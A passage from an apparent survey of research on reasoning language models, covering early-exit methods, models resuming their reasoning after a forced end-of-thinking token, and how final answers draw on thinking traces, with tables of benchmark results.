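which is the earliest point with the highest share. On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after this point, and accuracy was 9.0 percentage points lower at the end of the trace than at this point.

The 64.3% counts all of the thinking on problems the model never solves as excess. If every answer along a trace is wrong, P(k) is always 0, so its earliest maximum is at the very start. The model couldn't have known that it would fail on these problems, so the 64.3% doesn't measure how much of the text was useless.

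Hindsight also raises both figures. A trace that wavers between four options may lean towards the right one for a while, and this method will pick that moment. The loss of accuracy was largest on the multiple-choice questions of GPQA-Diamond, at 17.0 points, and smallest on MATH-500, at 1.8. Leaning towards the right option by chance can't fully explain the loss, because it was 12.4 points on programming problems, where a model can hardly guess the answer. But choosing the highest share also picks up sampling noise. With only 4 of the 16 answers at each point, the estimates would have been 74.7% and 11.1 points, so the published figures would probably fall with more than 16.

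Guan and colleagues then used the known answers again to calculate the best accuracy that three types of method could reach with a given number of thinking tokens. Full thinking reached 72.3% accuracy in these tests.

| What the method chooses | Thinking tokens needed to match full thinking | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full thinking or none, for each question | 71% | About 73% |
| A token limit for each question | 35% | About 76% |
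| A stopping point for each trace | 14% | About 81% |

Guan and colleagues tested three published methods, one of each type, with ThinkBrake as the early-exit method. Each performed worse than the best achievable result for its type.

The 86% in the last row includes thinking on problems the model never solves, so it does not mean that 86% of thinking is unnecessary. Suppose a model attempts ten problems and spends 1,000 tokens on each. It could answer four without thinking, it needs all 1,000 tokens for three, and it never solves the other three. A method with the answer key would spend tokens only on the three problems that need them, and would match the model's seven correct answers with 30% of the tokens. In practice, a method would need to recognise in advance which problems are hopeless. Subhnil and colleagues found that even a probe that reads the whole trace often rates such failures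 as likely successes.

### Reasoning that continues after a forced stop

All of these savings depend on the model stopping its reasoning when the software inserts the end-of-thinking token. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, measured how often the model instead generates a second end-of-thinking token in the answer phase. They tested four models on five sets of maths and science questions, using both DEER and DynaSoR. The table gives the average share of cases in which this happened.

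| Model | DEER | DynaSoR |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

It never happened when the model ended its thinking naturally. With R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and DEER on MATH-500, it was rare when the early exit removed less than 20% of the trace and happened in about 40% of cases when the exit removed more than 90%.

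The text between the two tokens looks like more thinking. In that model's affected AIME cases with DEER, this text had a median length of 4,674 tokens and typically contained 22 instances of "Wait". The text after the second token had a median length of 463 tokens and typically contained no "Wait". Across the model's 168 affected early exits with DEER, the length of the text between the tokens correlated with the number of thinking tokens the exit had removed (0.67). The length of the text after the second token correlated with the length of the answer phase after full thinking (0.71). The model seems to have resumed its interrupted thinking, ended it with the second token, and then written a normal answer.

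Koh and colleagues suspected that the answer phase paid too little attention to the inserted token. To test this, they added a constant α to the token's attention score, before the softmax, for every later position and in every attention head:

new score = query · key / √d + α

If an attention head gives the end-of-thinking token 1% of its attention, adding the constant α = 4 raises this to about 36%. In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with DEER, this change cut the share of affected cases from 16.3% to 3.8% and the average answer phase from 1,252 tokens to 667, while average accuracy rose slightly, from 73.3% to 75.1%. The effect is specific to the end-of-thinking token. Adding the constant to the opening tag, or to a token ten positions earlier, did not clearly reduce the continuation, and adding it to the token just before the end-of-thinking token made the problem worse.

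Preventing the model from generating a second end-of-thinking token instead lengthened the answer phase to 2,189 tokens and reduced accuracy to 69.4%. The second token is only a sign of continued reasoning, and without it the model has more difficulty finishing.

Some of this continued reasoning was useful. The attention change reduced accuracy from 91.9% to 79.8% on the 99 affected MATH-500 problems, and from 84.1% to 68.2% on the 44 affected GSM8K problems. This was probably not because the intervention damaged the model's performance in general, since accuracy on the 401 unaffected MATH-500 problems rose from 86.3% to 89.5%. DEER had probably removed reasoning that the model needed for some of the affected problems, and the model had made up for it in the answer phase.

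Koh and colleagues examined QwQ-32B's trial answers on MATH-500 at the point where DEER stopped the thinking. The trial answer was correct in 332 cases and wrong in 111, though some may have been wrong only because the software limited them to 30 tokens. When the trial answer was wrong, the model generated a second end-of-thinking token 76.6% of the time, compared with 40.4% over all MATH-500 problems. QwQ-32B's average accuracy over five sets of questions was almost the same with DEER (83.2%) as with full thinking (83.1%), but this is weak evidence that the removed thinking was unnecessary, because the model often replaced it.

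A forced stop can also make the removed thinking look more important than it was. When DEER stopped R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's thinking early, the model's average accuracy fell from 51.7% to 42.5%. Koh and colleagues then increased attention to the inserted token without changing the shortened traces, and accuracy recovered to 48.0%. More than half of the loss therefore came from a poor transition to the answer rather than from missing reasoning.

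### Counting the answer tokens

If the model continues reasoning in its answer, counting only thinking tokens overstates the reduction in tokens. The table compares the reductions in thinking tokens and in all tokens, calculated from Koh and colleagues' averages without the attention change.

| Model and method | Thinking tokens saved | All tokens saved | Accuracy, full thinking → early exit |
|---|---|---|---|
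| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, DEER | 26% | 19% | 51.7% → 42.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, DynaSoR | 48% | 36% | 51.7% → 43.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, DEER | 32% | 26% | 83.5% → 82.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, DynaSoR | 64% | 40% | 83.5% → 73.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, DEER | 22% | 4% | 76.9% → 73.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, DynaSoR | 45% | 14% | 76.9% → 74.0% |
| QwQ-32B, DEER | 44% | 9% | 83.1% → 83.2% |
| QwQ-32B, DynaSoR | 57% | 25% | 83.1% → 84.2% |

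DEER saved QwQ-32B 2,161 thinking tokens but only 515 tokens overall. The early-exit runs had a separate, more generous limit for the answer phase, so a stricter limit might have produced larger savings, perhaps with lower accuracy. QwQ-32B still reasons when the thinking phase is skipped. When the software supplied an empty thinking block, the answer phase averaged 4,794 tokens, almost as long as the model's usual thinking, and accuracy was still 79.7%.

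Yang and colleagues and Akgül and colleagues count the whole output, while Song and colleagues and Guan and colleagues count only thinking tokens. Guan and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 tokens for each answer, so a model could do a lot of uncounted reasoning there. One of their six models, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, often continued reasoning in Koh and colleagues' tests. The 14% of thinking tokens needed to match full thinking may therefore be too low.

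Trial answers also take time, even though the software discards most of them. Yang and colleagues found that DEER reduced response times on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, another set of competition problems, by 28% to 40%. When the trial answers ran in parallel with the rest of the trace, the reduction was 36% to 59%.

Ending the thinking more cleanly gives a better estimate of how much of it the model can do without. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with DEER, Koh and colleagues also tried inserting a short phrase announcing the answer just before the end-of-thinking token. The model then produced a second end-of-thinking token in only 0.1% of cases, and the answer phase averaged 444 tokens. The total saving was 21%, and accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 76.9% for full thinking. Stopping where DEER did therefore cut about a fifth of this model's output with little loss of average accuracy, although the missing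 output still made a difference on some problems.

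## What the answer takes from the finished thinking

When a model finishes thinking, the hidden state at the closing tag might already summarize the result, so that the answer phase only has to put it into words. Or the model might attend back to the trace as it writes each word of the answer. The hidden state at the last thinking token is enough to predict almost perfectly whether the model will call a tool, but a worked answer contains much more than one yes-or-no decision.

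### Attention from the answer to the trace

*From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) studied three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. It measured how the answer's tokens divide their attention among the question, the trace, the two thinking tags and the answer's earlier tokens. Averaged over all layers and heads, the trace received a substantial share, though less than the answer's earlier tokens. The question received relatively little and the tags almost nothing.

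Zhang and colleagues infer that the tags mark boundaries rather than store a summary. But an average over hundreds of heads could hide a few that do attend to the closing tag. The tag also has some function despite the low average attention to it, because extra attention to it made models less likely to resume reasoning after a forced ending.

The heads that attend most to the trace are mainly in the middle layers, such as layers 8 to 16 of the 32-layer Llama model. In plots of one such head per model, the beginning of the answer attends to the beginning of the trace, and later parts attend to later parts. This forward movement often stops near a "wait" or "alternatively", which tends to follow a complete solution. If the trace also contains a second solution or a check, the head sometimes attends to it and the first solution at the same time. In these examples, the model seems to go through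 the solution again in order while it writes the answer.

Attention weights alone don't prove that the answer depends on the trace. A large weight on a value vector close to zero adds almost nothing, and later layers may not use what the head adds. The token that marks the start of the text receives noticeable attention in all three models, but no position comes before it, so its hidden state is the same for every question and contains nothing about the current one. A long trace can also receive more total attention just because of its length, since some heads in the earliest layers spread their attention almost evenly over punctuation and prepositions, and a long trace has a lot of both.

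A head's attention is also easy to overinterpret. In one of the paper's examples, the smallest model had to simplify 4(3r³ + 5r − 6) − 6(2r³ − r² + 4r) and write the result as Ar² + Br + C. The correct result is 6r² − 4r − 24, but the model left out the −24 when it wrote the simplified expression, so C really is 0 in that expression. Just afterwards, the model wrote that 0r³ is just 0 and can be ignored. One head attends strongly to this remark as the model writes that "C is 0". Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model confused the r³ term with the constant, although it had already dropped the −24 before making the remark.

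### Patching the stated conclusion

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the trace by using activation patching on pairs of simple questions. For example, one question is whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides, and its partner is the same question about a hexagon. They adjusted the two responses so that both traces end with the same phrase at the same positions, except for the number. They then copied the hidden state at that number from one run into the other, one layer at a time, and measured how much the model's preference between the two numbers changed when it wrote the final answer.

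On the paper's scale, 0 means that the patch had no effect and a value close to 1 means that the answer flipped. The largest effect in the main example was about 0.5. If 5 leads 6 by four logits in one run and trails it by four in the other, an effect of 0.5 gives the two numbers equal logits. This is a large effect for a single hidden state, but it falls short of flipping the answer, which the paper says such patches can do.

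The effect of patching the number in the trace fades in the middle layers. In about the same layers, patching the last tokens before the final answer begins to have an effect. The information therefore seems to move from the trace to the answer in these layers, which are roughly where the trace-reading heads are.

The patched token contains the conclusion, so the experiment doesn't show whether the answer also uses the reasoning behind it. The experiment also doesn't rule out a summary at the closing tag. The tag comes after the patched number and can attend to it, so some of the effect could reach the answer through the tag.

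### States and probabilities after the boundary

Hidden states from the answer phase can be better predictors of correctness than states from the whole response. Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, trained a small network, with about 2 million parameters, to choose among several solutions that a model has written to the same problem. It reads the model's hidden states at the end of each reasoning step and gives each solution a score s. For every pair of a correct solution i and an incorrect solution j, training minimises

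loss = log(1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

The loss is about 0.13 if the correct solution scores 2 points higher and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

Li and Zhu compared two versions of a network for Qwen3 in thinking mode. One version reads the trace and the answer, and the other reads only the states after the end-of-thinking token. The table shows results on MATH-500, where the network chose one of eight solutions to each problem.

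| Model | States read | Accuracy of the chosen solutions | AUROC within problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Trace and answer | 82.0% | 0.669 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Answer only | 83.7% | 0.736 |
| Qwen3-4B | Trace and answer | 86.3% | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-4B | Answer only | 87.0% | 0.884 |

The AUROC is calculated within problems, so problem difficulty can't explain the difference. But when a model solves most of the problems, the AUROC may be based on only a few of them. The gains in accuracy are small.

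Li and Zhu suggest that self-correction explains the difference. A state in the middle of a trace may reflect a wrong guess or a newly discovered mistake that the model later repairs. In the invented trace about numbers divisible by 4 or 6, the state after "So the total is 41" would reflect a wrong answer, which the trace later corrects to 33. After the closing tag, the model has usually finished correcting itself, so its states should reflect the answer it gives.

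They didn't test this explanation, and there is a simpler one. The network averages the states after processing them, so if a trace has 60 steps and the answer has 6, the answer contributes only one eleventh of the average. The network could learn to compensate, but it would need enough training examples. Comparing the two versions on traces without corrections would help distinguish the explanations, because self-correction could not explain a difference there.

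A single state can also predict correctness fairly well. Li and Zhu turned off thinking in Qwen3-1.7B and predicted whether its solutions were correct, using either the last state alone or the states at the end of every step. On GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.691 for the last state and 0.714 for the states from every step. However, the last state comes after the model has written its answer, so this result doesn't show that the state at the closing tag already contains the answer.

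Tokens in the answer phase are also more predictable than tokens in the thinking phase. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, measured the share of tokens whose log-probability is above the average for the response. For example, if four tokens have log-probabilities of −0.1, −0.1, −0.2 and −2.0, the average is −0.6 and the share is 75%. Across five models, this share was 3% to 20% higher in the answer phase.

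Zeng and colleagues take this to mean that the model has formed a definite conclusion by the time it answers. But we would also expect predictable tokens if the model rereads the trace as it answers and repeats a derivation from it, so the result fits both explanations.

### A stored trace against changed evidence

Researchers can test whether an answer follows the trace or the evidence by making the two disagree. Li, Shi and Li (2026) did this in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, using questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two datasets in which the model has to combine facts from several paragraphs. For each question, they made a second version of the supporting paragraphs with a different answer, for example by changing Jimmy Fallon's birthplace. The model wrote a trace from each version. They then paired each version with the trace from the other and asked for an answer.

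They did this in two configurations. In continuation, the prompt contains the question and the current evidence. The software puts the stored trace inside the model's own thinking block, closes the block, and has the model write a short answer. The separate call is a new request with thinking turned off. It contains the question, the trace as ordinary text, and the current evidence, in that order. The table shows which source the answers followed. The remaining answers matched both sources or neither.

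| Model and dataset | Continuation, follows trace | Continuation, follows evidence | Separate call, follows trace | Separate call, follows evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, HotpotQA | 69.4% | 24.0% | 15.9% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, HotpotQA | 77.6% | 13.6% | 19.8% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 72.2% | 14.1% | 34.0% | 60.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MuSiQue | 82.6% | 11.8% | 31.1% | 62.1% |
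| Gemma 4 E4B, MuSiQue | 75.8% | 9.5% | 27.7% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 79.8% | 10.7% | 52.3% | 40.7% |

When the trace was in the thinking block, the models mostly repeated its outdated conclusion. In a separate call, they mostly followed the current evidence, except for Qwen3-14B on MuSiQue.

In the continuation experiment, the researchers stored only the text of the trace, so the network recomputed every hidden state in it with the new evidence in context. Those states could have reflected the conflict, but the answer usually followed the old conclusion anyway. The hidden states from the original run were gone, so the influence must have come from the words of the trace.

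The order of the inputs explains much of the difference between the configurations. When Li and colleagues put the evidence before the trace in the separate call, Gemma followed the evidence in 37.8% of HotpotQA conflicts instead of 74.2%, and Qwen3-14B in 28.8% instead of 60.1%. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less, from 78.0% to 70.8%. The thinking block or the instruction that comes with it seems to matter more for that model. Presenting the trace as the model's own earlier reasoning didn't make any of the three models follow it more often.

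When the trace and the evidence agreed, removing the trace lowered accuracy by 4.7 to 14.4 percentage points in continuation and by 3.7 to 19.0 points in a separate call, so the trace was about as useful in both configurations. Removing a trace can therefore show that it helps, but not whether the model would follow it when it conflicts with the evidence.

Prior knowledge probably has an effect too. Li and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger model, with separate calls only. It followed the trace in 16.1% of conflicts when the trace gave the invented answer, but in 54.4% when the trace gave the original one. The model may have already known many of the original answers, and some edited paragraphs may still have implied them.

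Telling the model to check the trace didn't help. Li and colleagues instructed Qwen3-14B to compare each step with the evidence and to follow the evidence when the two conflicted. In continuation on HotpotQA, it still followed the trace in 73.6% of conflicts, compared with 72.2% without the instruction. But the model had to give a short answer right after the closing tag, so it had no room to write out the check. When it could reason again from the current evidence, with the old trace supplied as possibly outdated notes, it followed the evidence in 86.6% of conflicts.

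### Which parts of the trace matter

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the trace while keeping all the evidence. This table shows the accuracy of two Qwen3 models in continuation, counting only exact matches with the correct answer.

| Trace supplied | 4B, HotpotQA | 14B, HotpotQA | 4B, MuSiQue | 14B, MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 48.0% | 53.1% | 29.9% | 35.9% |
| Last line only | 46.0% | 52.2% | 30.0% | 34.7% |
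| Everything but the last line | 42.1% | 50.2% | 21.4% | 32.2% |
| No trace | 41.8% | 43.7% | 18.2% | 25.6% |
| Trace from another question | 7.2% | 8.7% | 1.1% | 1.2% |

The last line alone was almost as useful as the full trace, and Li and colleagues conclude that the answer draws mainly on the trace's conclusion. Their explanation fits the smaller model better than the larger one. Without the last line, the 14-billion-parameter model still kept about two thirds of the trace's benefit. It could presumably work out the conclusion from the earlier steps, so the last line was useful but mostly redundant.

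In the last row, a trace from another question reduced accuracy to below 10%, even though the prompt contained all the evidence. When the researchers replaced only the correct answer in the trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph, 40% to 64% of previously correct answers became wrong, depending on the model and dataset. In 28% to 42% of cases, the model gave the inserted title as its answer. Deleting the step closest to the supporting evidence made only 5% to 16% of the answers wrong.

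These traces are much shorter than the ones reasoning models usually write. In the HotpotQA conflicts, Qwen3-14B's traces averaged 68 tokens, so the last line made up a large part of each trace. A trace of several thousand tokens may contain several candidate answers, and the model may then have to read more of it to find the right one.

### Answers that depart from the trace

In longer traces, models often ignore a last line that contradicts the rest. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) added a different conclusion to the end of finished traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. They either stated the new conclusion without support or had GPT-4o-mini write an argument for it. Six models then continued from these traces, either answering immediately or writing an explanation first. The table shows how often four of the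 models gave the inserted answer on GPQA-Diamond.

| Model | Unsupported, immediate answer | Unsupported, explanation first | Argued, immediate answer | Argued, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 77% | 23% | 39% | 20% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 40% | 17% | 63% | 43% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 24% | 15% | 54% | 28% |
| QwQ-32B | 12% | 17% | 28% | 21% |

These models gave the inserted answer less often when they explained first, except for QwQ-32B with unsupported conclusions. In one example, a question about a percentage of people in Tunisia, the edited trace ends by choosing B. QwQ-32B chooses B when it answers immediately, but A when it writes an explanation first.

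This comparison helps show whether the answer is already fixed at the closing tag. The question and the trace are the same in both conditions, so the hidden state at the tag is the same too. Yet on GPQA-Diamond, the immediate answer and the explained answer differed in 16% to 51% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, the state at the tag had not fixed the answer, and what the model wrote afterwards affected it. On a set of factual questions from MMLU, the two answers differed in only 5% to 22% of cases.

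Xiong and colleagues describe such departures from the inserted conclusion as unfaithful, but they may be sensible. A sentence that abruptly contradicts a long argument is weak evidence against it, so a model that reads the whole trace has good reason to disregard the sentence. The models may also be less certain after a contradiction than after an ordinary trace, so these rates don't show how often answers normally depart from the thinking.

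Reinforcement learning may make models less likely to follow an inserted conclusion, though the evidence here comes from only one pair of models. Skywork-OR1-32B is a version of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with further reinforcement learning. Averaged over the four conditions, it gave the inserted answer 29.9% of the time on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 40.8% for the original model. On the MMLU questions, the figures were 49.6% and 81.8%.

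Natural mismatches seem to be much rarer, at least in English. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) collected responses to multiple-choice questions about history, politics and general facts in six languages. They translated the responses into English, removed the final answers, and had Llama 4 Scout choose the option the remaining reasoning supported. They counted a mismatch if Llama's choice differed from the model's own answer or the reasoning was inconclusive.

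For Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, the mismatch rate was 0.9% in English, 1.7% in Spanish, 3.2% in Hindi and 8.5% in Korean. Without thinking, it was 2.2% in English and 9.8% in Korean. Mismatches were more common when the final answer was wrong. In thinking mode, they made up 3.4% of the wrong answers in English and 18.0% in Korean.

The exact rates are uncertain. Llama 4 Scout matched the two human annotators on only 62.5% of the 24 examples where they agreed with each other. Translation could also make a sound argument look inconclusive, which may account for some of the difference between languages. Ovalle and colleagues tested six models, but only Qwen3-32B in thinking mode.

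### One summary vector or renewed reading

The evidence suggests that the model rereads the trace while answering rather than relying on a single summary vector, most clearly when it has to explain its answer. The strongest evidence is that the same closing tag led to different answers, since a complete summary at the tag should have produced the same answer both times. The attention patterns are weaker evidence for rereading. In short traces, however, the model may reread little more than the conclusion, and a single vector may well be enough for a decision between two actions.

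A more direct test would remove the trace only after the model has processed the closing tag. Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment, hiding the trace's stored keys and values instead of deleting its text. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell from 48.4% to 40.0% for Qwen3-4B and from 53.3% to 43.4% for Qwen3-14B, about as low as when they deleted the text. If the model had already processed the closing tag when the trace was hidden, any summary stored at the tag would still have been available, and the drop would show that it wasn't enough to maintain accuracy. But the paper doesn't specify whether the trace was hidden before or after the model processed the tag.

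Researchers could test whether the answer relies on a summary stored at the closing tag or on rereading the trace. They could let the network process the whole trace and the tag, and only then block the answer's attention to the trace. If the states at the tag hold a full summary, the answer should stay the same. Researchers could also leave the trace available and replace the states at the tag with those from another question. A model that rereads the trace should still reach its original answer.
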